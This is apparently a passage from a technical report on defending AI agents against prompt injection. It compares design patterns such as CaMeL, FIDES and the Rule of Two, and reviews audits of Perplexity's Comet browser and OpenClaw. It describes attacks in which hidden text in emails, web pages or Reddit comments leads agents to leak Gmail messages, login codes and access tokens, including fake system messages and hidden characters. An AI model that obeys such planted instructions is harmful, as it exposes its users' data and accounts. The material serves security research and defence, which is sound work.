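The mail assistant's attack tree has two kinds of leaf. Some depend on how the model behaves. For example, the model may follow instructions in a hostile email, and the probability varies with the model and the email's wording, so only testing can estimate it. Others depend on the harness, such as whether the send tool accepts an unknown recipient. If ordinary code checks every recipient against a fixed list that the model cannot change, the tool will reject an unknown address no matter what the model writes.

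A structural claim has the form "this action cannot happen, whatever the model outputs". An assessor checks it by examining the design and the code. A measured claim has the form "the model rarely does this". Checking it takes repeated tests, and the result applies only to the kinds of task and attack tested. OpenAI asks for structural protection when it advises companies that authorization and policy controls must keep working even if an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

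Test scores alone don't distinguish a model that resists the tested attacks from a design that also protects against untested ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacked tasks per configuration on a version of AgentDojo for several cooperating agents. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, either without any added defence or inside multi-CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the models that choose actions. In both cases the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate runs from 0 to 0.4%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the undefended model's score may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark. The case for multi-CaMeL also rests on its design, so it covers attacks that nobody has tried, as long as the design's assumptions hold and the code implements it correctly.

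### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they propose six patterns that limit what an agent can do.

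| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the model, but the assistant can't summarise mail |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the wording of a reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model instance reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get itself into the wrong category |
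| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools without seeing untrusted text, while another reads that text but has no tools | Distort a summary or draft |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to models without tools | Distort a summary or draft |
| Context minimization | The harness deletes text from the context once it has served its purpose | Much the same as before, since this pattern mainly targets hostile text in the user's prompt |

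In a case study of an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the assistant to lose little by planning in advance, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. Costa and colleagues' classification of AgentDojo's tasks supports this for office work. In the suite with email, calendar and files, only 5% of tasks required the agent to see data before it could choose its actions, compared with 43–44% in the banking and Slack suites.

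The patterns protect the choice of actions better than the content of those actions. In the same case study, a hostile email could make the assistant hide private information in its reply using non-printing characters, so a user who approved every draft would not see it.

### One request through CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which combines the code-then-execute pattern with labels on data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three main parts. A privileged model writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text, and an interpreter runs the plan and checks a policy at each tool call.

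Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to find the latest message from ann@plumber.example, look up the opening hours at plumber.example, and reply to arrange a visit. The plan might look like this:

```
message = latest_email(sender="ann@plumber.example")
page = fetch_page("plumber.example")
reply = ask_quarantined_model("Propose a visit during opening hours", message, page)
send_email(to="ann@plumber.example", body=reply)
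```

1. The privileged model writes this program from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before anything has opened an email or a web page.
2. The interpreter runs the first two lines and stores the results in variables. It labels the message as coming from Ann and readable by Ann and the user, and the page as coming from the website and readable by anyone.
3. The quarantined model reads both texts and drafts a reply. The draft inherits both sources, and only Ann and the user may read it.
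4. Before sending, the interpreter passes the recipient, the body and their labels to a policy function. The address came from the user's request and Ann may read the body, so the policy allows the email.

The CaMeL paper calls these labels capabilities. They record where a value came from and who may read it, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant access to an object.

Suppose Ann's message contains a hidden instruction to forward the bank's latest message to a stranger. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it has no tools, and no line of the program reads the bank's mail. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one. The hidden text can still alter the draft, for example by making it accept a quote for twice the usual price.

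### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Later tests found larger drops in task completion, which have two separate causes.

The first cause is planning without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured its effect on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional multi-agent tasks, with no security policies configured. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers first had to add the format of every result to the tool descriptions. Skipping this step would make the measured drop in task success larger.

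The second cause is the policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Without policy checks, it completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 of 48 with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 of 48 (37.5%) with either model. The 95% confidence interval extends about 27 points either way, and banking is a hard case because many of its tasks ask the agent to read a document and act on it. But Garby and colleagues cite a similar result for TypeGuard, another design that enforces information-flow policies. On the Slack suite, TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 under the latter conditions.

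*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it caused the largest loss of utility when there were no attacks. ROPE, a newer design that also tracks where data came from, reduced this utility by at most 7 points. Several of the *AutoDojo* researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent comparison would be useful.

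### Checking labels at run time

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets the model choose its next action after each tool result, as in the ordinary agent loop, rather than requiring a complete plan in advance. The harness hides any result that would make the context less trusted or more confidential. It stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it.

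The harness can also restrict the form of that answer. Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to add a calendar entry if any new message requests a meeting. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns only yes or no. A policy may let the main model receive this bit and continue, because one bit is unlikely to carry an instruction, although an attacker could still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong answer.

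Before each tool call, the harness checks the trust and confidentiality labels of each argument separately. A policy can therefore require an email's recipient to come from a trusted source but let the body depend on untrusted text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks.

| AgentDojo suite | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
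|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovered part of the loss in three suites. In travel, the policies allowed many tools to run in an untrusted context anyway, so the variables only made the tasks harder for the model. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks.

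The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks, 21 against FIDES without checks and none against FIDES with checks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks, but the researchers reclassified them by hand. One reason for such corrections was that the policy permitted the action, such as sending a Slack message without a link. The zero therefore means that no attack violated the policies, though attackers may still have achieved something the policies allowed.

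### Successors from 2026

CaMeL's policies look at one tool call at a time. With CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software translates the plan into a finite set of states and transitions, and a model checker then searches every possible path for a violation. A rule for the mail assistant could be:

AG(send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "at every step on every path", so the rule forbids any plan that could send an email to an address from an untrusted source. Other rules can set the order of steps, such as requiring a confirmation before a payment. If a plan fails, the checker returns the path that broke the rule and the planner tries again. The method assumes every loop could run any number of times, so it doesn't miss violations in later rounds but can reject safe plans.

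Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on a small programming language with a machine-checked security proof. The theorem states, roughly, that data with a restrictive label cannot influence results with a less restrictive one, except through whether the program finishes. CaMeL has no comparable proof. With enforcement on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL completed with its checks on. Attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models.

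Part of that advantage comes from endorsement, which lets Randori's planner mark certain untrusted data as trusted. The planner can do this only while writing the plan, before it has seen the data. Removing this option lowered utility from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. Both successful attacks used endorsed data.

Combining protected agents can also break the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected an orchestrator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent messages, each with its own CaMeL. They planted an instruction in the database and asked the orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first two agents followed their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary, which carried the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as a user's trusted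 instruction, so the agent emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

Multi-CaMeL fixes this by splitting every request between agents into a trusted instruction and a set of variables that the receiving planner cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate over five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Every successful attack on the separate CaMeL agents crossed the same unprotected boundary, so the 0.2% rate could rise if an attacker knew about that boundary and concentrated on it.

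### The Rule of Two as a first check

Few products use such systems, and an assessor may want an initial answer before reading any code. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) provides a quick test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
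- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously. It requires human approval or another reliable form of validation.

The mail assistant has all three once it opens the inbox. For a similar agent, Meta suggests either processing only mail from trustworthy senders, which removes A, or restricting C by sending only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Web requests need a limit too. Meta's example travel assistant may open only URLs returned by trusted sources, not URLs it constructed itself.

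The rule extends Simon Willison's lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the inclusion of state changes, because injected text can also make an agent delete files or send messages. In a later addition, he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", since an agent without private data can still do damage if a stranger's text controls its actions. Meta has since changed the diagram and treats the rule as a minimum, not as sufficient security.

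Memory creates another difficulty, because the rule applies to one session at a time. A session that browses the web without private data and a later session that answers only known senders each seem to have two properties. But if the first can save a note that the second reads, the second also has property A.

The exception for human approval means the design alone no longer guarantees protection. Protection also depends on how often people notice a harmful request, which has to be measured. Meta itself gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning.

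### Verifying the policy and the code

A design can enforce a policy perfectly and still be insecure if the policy is wrong. In their evaluation of FIDES, Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. This gave them a clear baseline, but an assessor of a real product has no list of the fields that attackers will use, so the labels have to come from an analysis of who can write to each source. For the mail assistant, the assessor can then go through the nine dangerous paths in the data-flow diagram and name the rule that blocks each one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes three main mechanisms for securing agents, including verifiable generation of least-privilege policies, which grant only the access a task needs. It also says that applying these mechanisms requires further research.

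The code that enforces a design's guarantees needs its own review. Garby and colleagues found several flaws in CaMeL's interpreter. When a program inserted an untrusted value into fixed text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted. It also leaked secrets through conditional changes. If a secret determines whether a program changes a variable, the variable's value can reveal the secret even if it stays the same. CaMeL updated the variable's label only when the change happened, so the program could send out the unchanged variable as public data.

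A third flaw was outside the interpreter, in the code that controls CaMeL's new attempts after a plan fails. This code doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about secret data, so unlimited attempts could reveal the whole secret.

A product may also borrow only the idea of such a system. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark paper, tested a simplified "CaMeL-style" control for agents that run shell commands. The control derived a policy from the user's request and checked commands against it, but it had neither CaMeL's interpreter nor its quarantined model. In tests on five models, it left the attack success rate roughly unchanged. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation. An assessor who reads "uses the CaMeL approach" in a product's documentation should therefore check which of CaMeL's parts the product contains.

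### Channels outside the guarantee

Every formal secrecy guarantee depends on how it defines a leak. FIDES satisfies explicit secrecy, which means that secret data cannot flow directly into a public output. This guarantee does not cover what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls. Suppose the mail assistant looks up a lender's website only if the bank's latest message reports an overdraft. The request contains no private text, but the website's operator can infer the overdraft from its arrival. Costa and colleagues decided against a stronger guarantee because it would essentially forbid every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

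Their model also excludes timing and the size of network packets. It also excludes the final answer to the user, which they treat as harmless when checking policies. That is reasonable for preventing theft, but it still allows a stranger's email to produce a misleading summary. An assessor should list such exclusions next to the guarantee and decide which matter for the product.

### Harm through permitted actions

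Garby and colleagues divided the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking suite into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan in advance should be enough to stop it. In the other 47, the legitimate plan already contained what the attacker needed, so stopping the attack depends on the policies. A high overall score can hide poor results in this smaller group.

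Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The user asked the agent to read a bill and pay it, but the attacker had replaced the bill. The agent made the requested payment using details from the file the user had named. Debenedetti and colleagues place the same case outside CaMeL's threat model. No rule based on where data comes from can distinguish the false bill from a real one, because both come from the same untrusted file.

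A plan can also be so general that fixing it in advance doesn't protect the agent. In one banking task, the agent had to follow the instructions in a file precisely. With its policy checks off, CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that matched each possible instruction to a tool. Attackers could then use the file to choose the agent's action, even though the program never changed.

The plumber's quote raises the same problem for the mail assistant, because the reply goes to the person the user named and breaks no rule. The harness could hold back any message that commits the user to a payment, but recognising a commitment in ordinary prose takes a person or another model. The team has to measure how often either would miss one.

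## What published audits of agent products found

Garby and colleagues found flaws in CaMeL, a research prototype, by examining its code. Auditors do similar work on products. They are given source code, a running program or both, along with a scope and a time limit. Each finding they produce describes a flaw, the evidence for it, its severity and a way to fix it. For the gap in the mail assistant's confirmation rule, a finding might cite the harness code that exempts replies, include a test message that demonstrates the flaw, rate its severity as high, and recommend applying the rule to all outgoing mail.

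OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can execute commands, read and write files, and send messages through services such as WhatsApp and Slack. The project plans a code review covering 15 areas, from the code that runs the agent to the mobile apps and ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons called skills. Over about eight weeks, reviewers would read the security-critical code by hand, scan it with automated tools, try documented attacks on a running system and examine the trust boundaries. The project promises to fix all critical and high-severity findings before disclosure, then publish a summary and provide the full report on request. It aims to fix critical flaws reported by outsiders within seven days, high-severity ones within 30 and medium-severity ones within 90.

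### The Comet audit

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. Comet's sidebar assistant can read the current page and the browsing history, and can operate the browser much as a person would. Trail of Bits did the audit in April 2025 and described it in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026.

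The auditors began with a threat model based on TRAIL, the firm's own threat modeling process. They divided the browser into two primary trust zones: the user's machine, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions. (The model the firm published in January 2026 has four zones.) Next they looked at the assistant's tools, such as those for fetching a web address, controlling the browser and searching the history, because these tools create paths for data between the zones. An attacker who could steer the tools might take private data from sites where the user was logged in, or act in the user's name.

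That gave the testers a specific goal. The user would ask for a summary of a page that an attacker controlled, and the user's Gmail messages would end up on the attacker's server. Trail of Bits identified four techniques that helped to achieve it:

- Summarization instructions are page text that claims to explain how to summarise the page. The agent often followed them.
- Fake security mechanisms present the harmful step as a check the agent has to pass, such as a CAPTCHA.
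- Fake system instructions imitate the format of messages from the developer.
- Fake user requests imitate the format of messages from the user.

The auditors used these techniques, sometimes combining two, to build five working attacks that all extracted email. In most of them, the hostile page directed the agent to an address that redirected to Gmail, and the agent treated the mailbox as a continuation of the page. The design flaw is that the agent could access the user's logged-in session on one website while performing a task on another.

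In one Trail of Bits test, an attack succeeded using a fake system warning that contained several accidental misspellings. When the testers corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A tester who tried only the corrected version might have recorded a successful defence. The post doesn't report how many times the testers ran either version, so chance may explain part of the difference.

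Trail of Bits advises companies that build AI into products to model threats from the start of development; keep system instructions, user input and external content at separate trust levels; test systematically for prompt injection; give the agent only the permissions it needs; and validate and monitor AI input as they would any other untrusted input. Limiting permissions does the most of these to contain the damage when the model follows instructions from a hostile page.

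Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the work had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch" and now informed its continuing tests. Trail of Bits refers readers to a blog post and a research paper by Perplexity on how it addressed the findings. Trail of Bits' own post includes no success rates and no retest of the fixes. It is good evidence that the attacks worked in April 2025, but readers can infer little from it about the browser that people later used.

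### Brave's finding in the same browser

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser that Brave reported to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Brave makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent when its staff examined Comet. In the demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page where a comment contained hidden instructions. The assistant looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted the address and the code in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the account.

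Chaikin and Sahib attribute this to Comet passing page text to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. The audit had exposed the same weakness, since two of its four techniques disguise page text as a message from someone with more authority. But Trail of Bits assumed an attacker who controlled the page being summarised, while Brave's attacker only had to comment on someone else's page. A rule against sending data to unknown servers might have stopped all five attacks in the audit, but it would have allowed Brave's, which sent the stolen data out in a Reddit reply.

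Perplexity made an initial fix within two days, and Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. Brave published its account on 20 August, then added that further tests had shown the problem still wasn't fully mitigated.

Polley's statement and Brave's finding can both be true. Perplexity may have blocked the attacks Trail of Bits demonstrated without removing their common cause, or a later version may have reintroduced the problem. Anyone relying on a vendor's claim to have fixed a finding should therefore ask whether the fix blocks one attack or closes the path that attack used. For the mail assistant, removing a particular hostile phrase from incoming email would block one attack, while restricting whom the assistant can email would close the path.

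Brave's proposed defences, like the audit's recommendations, include separating page content from user requests and limiting permissions. Chaikin and Sahib also recommend an independent check that each action matches the user's request, explicit confirmation before sensitive steps such as sending email, and a clear separation between agentic and ordinary browsing. Confirmation would have helped in their demonstration only if it also applied to posting a comment.

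### Where 470 OpenClaw advisories fall

An advisory is a public notice of a security flaw, usually with a severity rating and a fix. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) of Texas A&M University classified 470 advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The analysis draws on these notices and on code from before and after the fixes.

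The paper classifies the advisories on two axes, the attack surface (the part of the system where the flaw is) and the stage of an attack at which someone could exploit the flaw. The advisories fall on ten surfaces. The abstract describes the second axis as types of technique, such as identity spoofing and policy bypass, but the matrix in the paper uses stages.

| Attack surface | What it covers | Advisories | Share |
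|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The central server that connects all other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel inputs | Messages from services such as Telegram and Slack | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | The rules that decide which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | The step from the model's request to a running tool | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | The sandbox around tools | 39 | 8.3% |
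| Plugins and skills | Add-ons from other developers | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Everything the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | The user's own files, commands and network | 3 | 0.6% |
| Model provider | The connection to the company that runs the model | 2 | 0.4% |
| Communication between agents | Messages from one agent to another | 1 | 0.2% |

The gateway also has the most serious flaws, with seven advisories rated critical and 47 rated high. Suwansathit and colleagues' detailed analysis mostly uses a February snapshot of 190 advisories, so their explanations of root causes may not hold for all 470.

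### The six-stage kill chain

The study's kill chain takes five stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques used in conventional intrusions, and adds context manipulation. The table applies these stages to the study's most serious chain of flaws, which OpenClaw has since fixed.

| Stage | What happens | In the gateway chain |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile content enters the system | A message, web page or skill reaches the agent |
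| Context manipulation | The content changes what the model produces | The model adopts the attacker's instructions |
| Execution | The agent makes a tool call it otherwise wouldn't | The call names the attacker's server as the gateway |
| Credential access | The attacker obtains a password or token | OpenClaw connects to that server and sends its access token |
| Privilege escalation | The attacker gains further rights | The token lets the attacker change the list of approved commands |
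| Impact | The attacker reaches the goal | A command of the attacker's choice runs on the user's computer |

Suwansathit and colleagues use code changes to document the last four stages. They describe the result as a complete attack by someone with no login, but the attacker still has to get the model to make the tool call, which is where prompt injection would be used. A count by surface lists these flaws under the gateway, so the 11 advisories for the context window understate how often prompt injection could contribute to an attack.

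Brodt and colleagues' promptware kill chain overlaps with much of the OpenClaw version but has separate stages for persistence and spread. The OpenClaw version has a separate stage for stealing credentials, which suits a product whose parts identify themselves to one another with tokens. The gateway chain also shows a limit of rating the severity of one flaw at a time. Suwansathit and colleagues report that its flaws were individually rated moderate or high, but together they gave an attacker control of the computer.

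### Trust decisions at each call site

Suwansathit and colleagues concluded that OpenClaw's main problem was that it made trust decisions separately at each call site (a place where one piece of code calls another), with no common policy across its components.

OpenClaw had 15 channel adapters, one for each messaging platform, each with its own code for checking whether a sender was on the user's list of approved people. Thirteen advisories in the February snapshot describe the same mistake, in which the adapter accepted a name that the sender could change. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, every account has a permanent identifier and a display name. If a user had approved "alice", anyone who changed their display name to "alice" could give the agent instructions. The developers' tests for name matching on Telegram passed because they checked whether the feature worked, not whether it was safe.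 Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13.

The command policy failed for a different reason: it checked a command's text, which the shell could interpret differently when it ran the command. OpenClaw's developers fixed three such gaps in three days in February, each in a separate code change. One gap involved a program that contains many other programs, so approving the outer program could also approve whatever ran inside it. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend interpreting commands as the shell would, or running approved commands without the shell.

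OpenClaw passed sandbox settings to Docker, the software that runs its containers, without checking them. A setting could therefore give the sandboxed agent control of Docker, and through it the whole computer. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the isolation had come from Docker's defaults, and OpenClaw had done nothing to enforce it.

A flaw in communication between agents is closest to the labelling problem in information-flow control. When one agent session sent a message to another, OpenClaw stored it in the same role as a user message. The fix records whether a message came from an external user, another session or the system itself. It also adds a note for the model to text that came from another session. The harness can rely on the record, but the note helps only if the model takes it into account.

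Suwansathit and colleagues propose a single policy boundary that would check where each request came from and what it asked for. The repeated mistake across adapters is strong evidence for shared identity checks. The case for one policy covering the whole system relies more on argument, because nobody has compared OpenClaw with a version built that way. One drawback of a shared component is that an error in it would affect every channel.

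The study includes one attack that no command policy would have stopped. A skill on ClawHub was advertised as a source of financial data, but its text included an instruction that the user first had to install another program. The agent relayed this to the user, and the program was malware. Suwansathit and colleagues say the attack ran entirely within the model's context, though the harmful code ran on the user's computer after the user followed the instructions. They suggest reviewing skills before publication, signing them, and marking their text in the context as third-party content.

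### What code review can find

Most of these flaws are familiar authentication, authorization and parsing errors, which a STRIDE review is designed to find. A changeable display name allows spoofing, a token sent to an attacker's server is information disclosure, and access to the list of approved commands allows elevation of privilege. An analyst who diagrammed the gateway, the adapters and the data flows between them would have had reason to check for all three, even without knowing how models behave.

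*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* supports this with a larger set of OpenClaw advisories. The researchers could recover usable vulnerable code for 446 of 602 advisories published by 15 May 2026. The largest classes were authorization bypass (77), path traversal (31) and command injection (30). In path traversal, a request reaches files outside its permitted folder.

They also measured how well two code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, could find the flaws. They wrote additional rules for both using 229 advisories from before April, then tested the scanners on 217 later ones. With only their standard rules, Semgrep detected 21.7% of the later flaws and CodeQL detected 13.8%. The additional rules raised these figures to 66.8% and 75.1%. The researchers counted a flaw as detected if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the fix changed, so some detections may have been unrelated warnings.

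On the entire current codebase, each scanner with the new rules produced at least about 3,500 findings. The researchers checked 50 by hand and judged six to be real examples of the pattern the rule described, a precision of 12%. The rules can therefore help a human auditor decide where to look, but the auditor has to read many false alarms. The rules also did poorly at finding incomplete lists of forbidden items, because code that omits an item looks the same as correct code.

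These results concern one product. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of 39 papers, provides a little evidence about other products. It uses the US National Vulnerability Database to confirm four patched flaws in production agent tools, including two in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### What advisory counts leave out

The 11 context-window advisories don't show that prompt injection is a minor risk for OpenClaw, because the project's rules exclude most such reports. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists common findings that the project closes without action, including attacks that consist only of prompt injection and don't bypass a policy, an authentication check or the sandbox. In a version of the page from May 2026, close to the period of the study, OpenClaw's guide to assessing reports already described treating prompt injection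 alone as proof of an authentication bypass as a misreading.

Without this rule, researchers could file a new report for every hostile sentence that a model followed, and developers could not fix them one at a time. The project tells users to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the resulting damage. But under the rule, a stranger's email could cause an agent to misuse its permissions without leading to an advisory.

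OpenClaw accepts a report when a prompt-injected model crosses a documented boundary. The public vulnerability database OSV describes such a case in *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*. OpenClaw had a hand-written list of settings that the model could not change, but developers did not add every new setting to it. As a result, a model under an attacker's influence could change some settings that affected security. GitLab lists a related flaw as medium severity and calls it a bypass of the guard between model and operator.

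Advisory counts also depend on who is looking and when. The command policy was the largest category in February (24.2% of advisories) but only the third largest by April (16.4%). New researchers had joined the search, so the change may reflect their interests as much as the product. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way to classify agents, reports that public trackers listed over 100 OpenClaw advisories, while vendors that used different rules for combining records reported larger totals. A product whose developers publish no advisories would have a count of zero. These counts therefore can't show whether OpenClaw is less secure than another agent.

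OpenClaw's official pages are also inconsistent about scope and default permissions. The security programme says that nothing is out of scope, but the trust model lists classes of report that the project will close. The programme also says that commands outside an approved list need the user's permission by default, whereas the trust model says that commands run on the user's computer without approval prompts by default, and that this is intentional. The default may have changed between the writing of the two pages, so an auditor should check the installed version and record its settings.

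*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested 205 attacks in 13 categories on a running instance of QClaw, an OpenClaw variant, and 113 (55.1%) succeeded. Attempts to obtain credentials succeeded 85.7% of the time. A different selection of attacks could give a very different overall success rate.

MITRE (2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm HiddenLayer in which a hostile web page made OpenClaw run a script. The script added instructions to future system prompts, so the attacker kept control after the first session. Unlike the advisory count, this demonstration shows what a prompt injection can lead to, though a single case can't show how often the attack would work.

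### Findings from the second half of 2026

More recent reports also describe model-related and conventional flaws. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within ten days in July, with targets ranging from Claude for Chrome to an agent's memory. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026), published the same month, describes a permission flaw in Google's agent platform. Someone with a single edit permission could create a rogue agent, and one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the project.

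*BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) described attacks through browser extensions on agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. A malicious extension is already inside the user's browser, so an auditor who trusted everything on the user's machine would leave this attacker out of the threat model, however thoroughly they tested with hostile web pages.

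These reports describe particular flaws and don't give the coverage of an audit with a defined scope. *The State of AI* (2026), from the security consultancy IOActive, summarises the problems in AI products that companies ship to customers as "Not exotic zero-days. Skipped fundamentals." (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about before the developer has a fix.) That agrees with the OpenClaw advisories, though IOActive sells security tests and its clients aren't a random sample.

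### Isolation, approval and logging in 70 projects

In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, Wei (2026) surveyed 70 projects as they stood in late March 2026 to find out which safeguards their designs included, rather than auditing one product in depth. Source code was openly available for 67 of them. For the other three, the survey used other public technical material, including a leaked copy of source code.

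AI agents helped search the code, but people made the final classifications. Human researchers rechecked 15 projects and initially agreed with 94% of the recorded entries. In large projects they read only samples of the code, so they could have missed a safeguard.

| Safeguard | Level | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | None: tools run directly on the host | 17% |
| Isolation | Separate process | 45% |
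| Isolation | Container | 31% |
| Isolation | WebAssembly sandbox, with fine-grained permissions | 7% |
| Logging | No security-event log | 40% |
| Logging | Basic text log | 35% |
| Logging | Structured record of actions, actors and times | 20% |
| Logging | Log designed to reveal later changes | 5% |

The percentages must be approximate or based on fewer than 70 projects, because no whole number out of 70 rounds to 45%, 35% or 5%. Wei describes approval as ranging from none, through one-off confirmation, to rules for when a person must intervene, but gives no counts. Readers therefore can't tell from the survey how many agents would ask before sending an email.

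The lack of security logs in 40% of projects matters for both audits and investigations. If the mail assistant sent a private message to a stranger, its user would need to know which email or web page was in its context and whether anyone had approved sending the message. A project without a security log might still save conversations, which could provide some of this information. A basic text log might record only that an email was sent.

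Wei found that more capable agents did not consistently have better safeguards. Some projects gave agents considerable power with only modest oversight, while others invested in safety early even though their agents had narrow abilities. The survey records whether a safeguard exists, not whether it works. For example, Wei puts OpenClaw's safety mechanisms in the "Enterprise" category, one of the labels for more elaborate designs, although researchers filed dozens of advisories against OpenClaw's command policy and container boundary. Measuring a safeguard's effect requires controlled comparisons of harnesses that run the same model.

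### Comparing the evidence

The five main sources differ in how easily others can check their findings. Trail of Bits and Brave demonstrated attacks on Perplexity's commercial browser, but Perplexity can change the browser and its servers, so another team may no longer be able to test the same system. The OpenClaw studies use public code with a history of every fix, which makes individual findings easier to check, though their classifications still depend on judgement.

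| Source | Access | Stated threat model | Evidence released | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Pre-launch browser, at the vendor's request | Two trust zones and the tools that connect them | Attack descriptions, excerpts and a video | Low: no version number or count of attempts |
| Chaikin and Sahib | Released browser, without a commission | A stranger who can place text on a web page | Attack steps, a video and a dated disclosure history | Low: the product has changed since |
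| Suwansathit and colleagues | Public advisories and code changes | Ten attack surfaces and six stages | Advisory identifiers and code before and after fixes | Good for individual flaws, lower for the classification |
| *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* | Public source code and advisories | Five boundaries derived from STRIDE | Detection rates, tool versions and the exact code revision scanned | Good for the scans, for a team with the same rules |
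| Wei | Public source code and technical documents | None: a survey of design choices | Project list, coding rules and summary tables | Partial: the coded dataset is not public |

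## How benchmarks and red-team frameworks test an agent

Audits are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and stops when its time runs out. Benchmark scores are easier to compare, but to interpret one, a reader has to know how the designers built each test.

### The parts of a test

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides a test into parts that researchers can change separately. The table shows what these parts could be in a test of the mail assistant.

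| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
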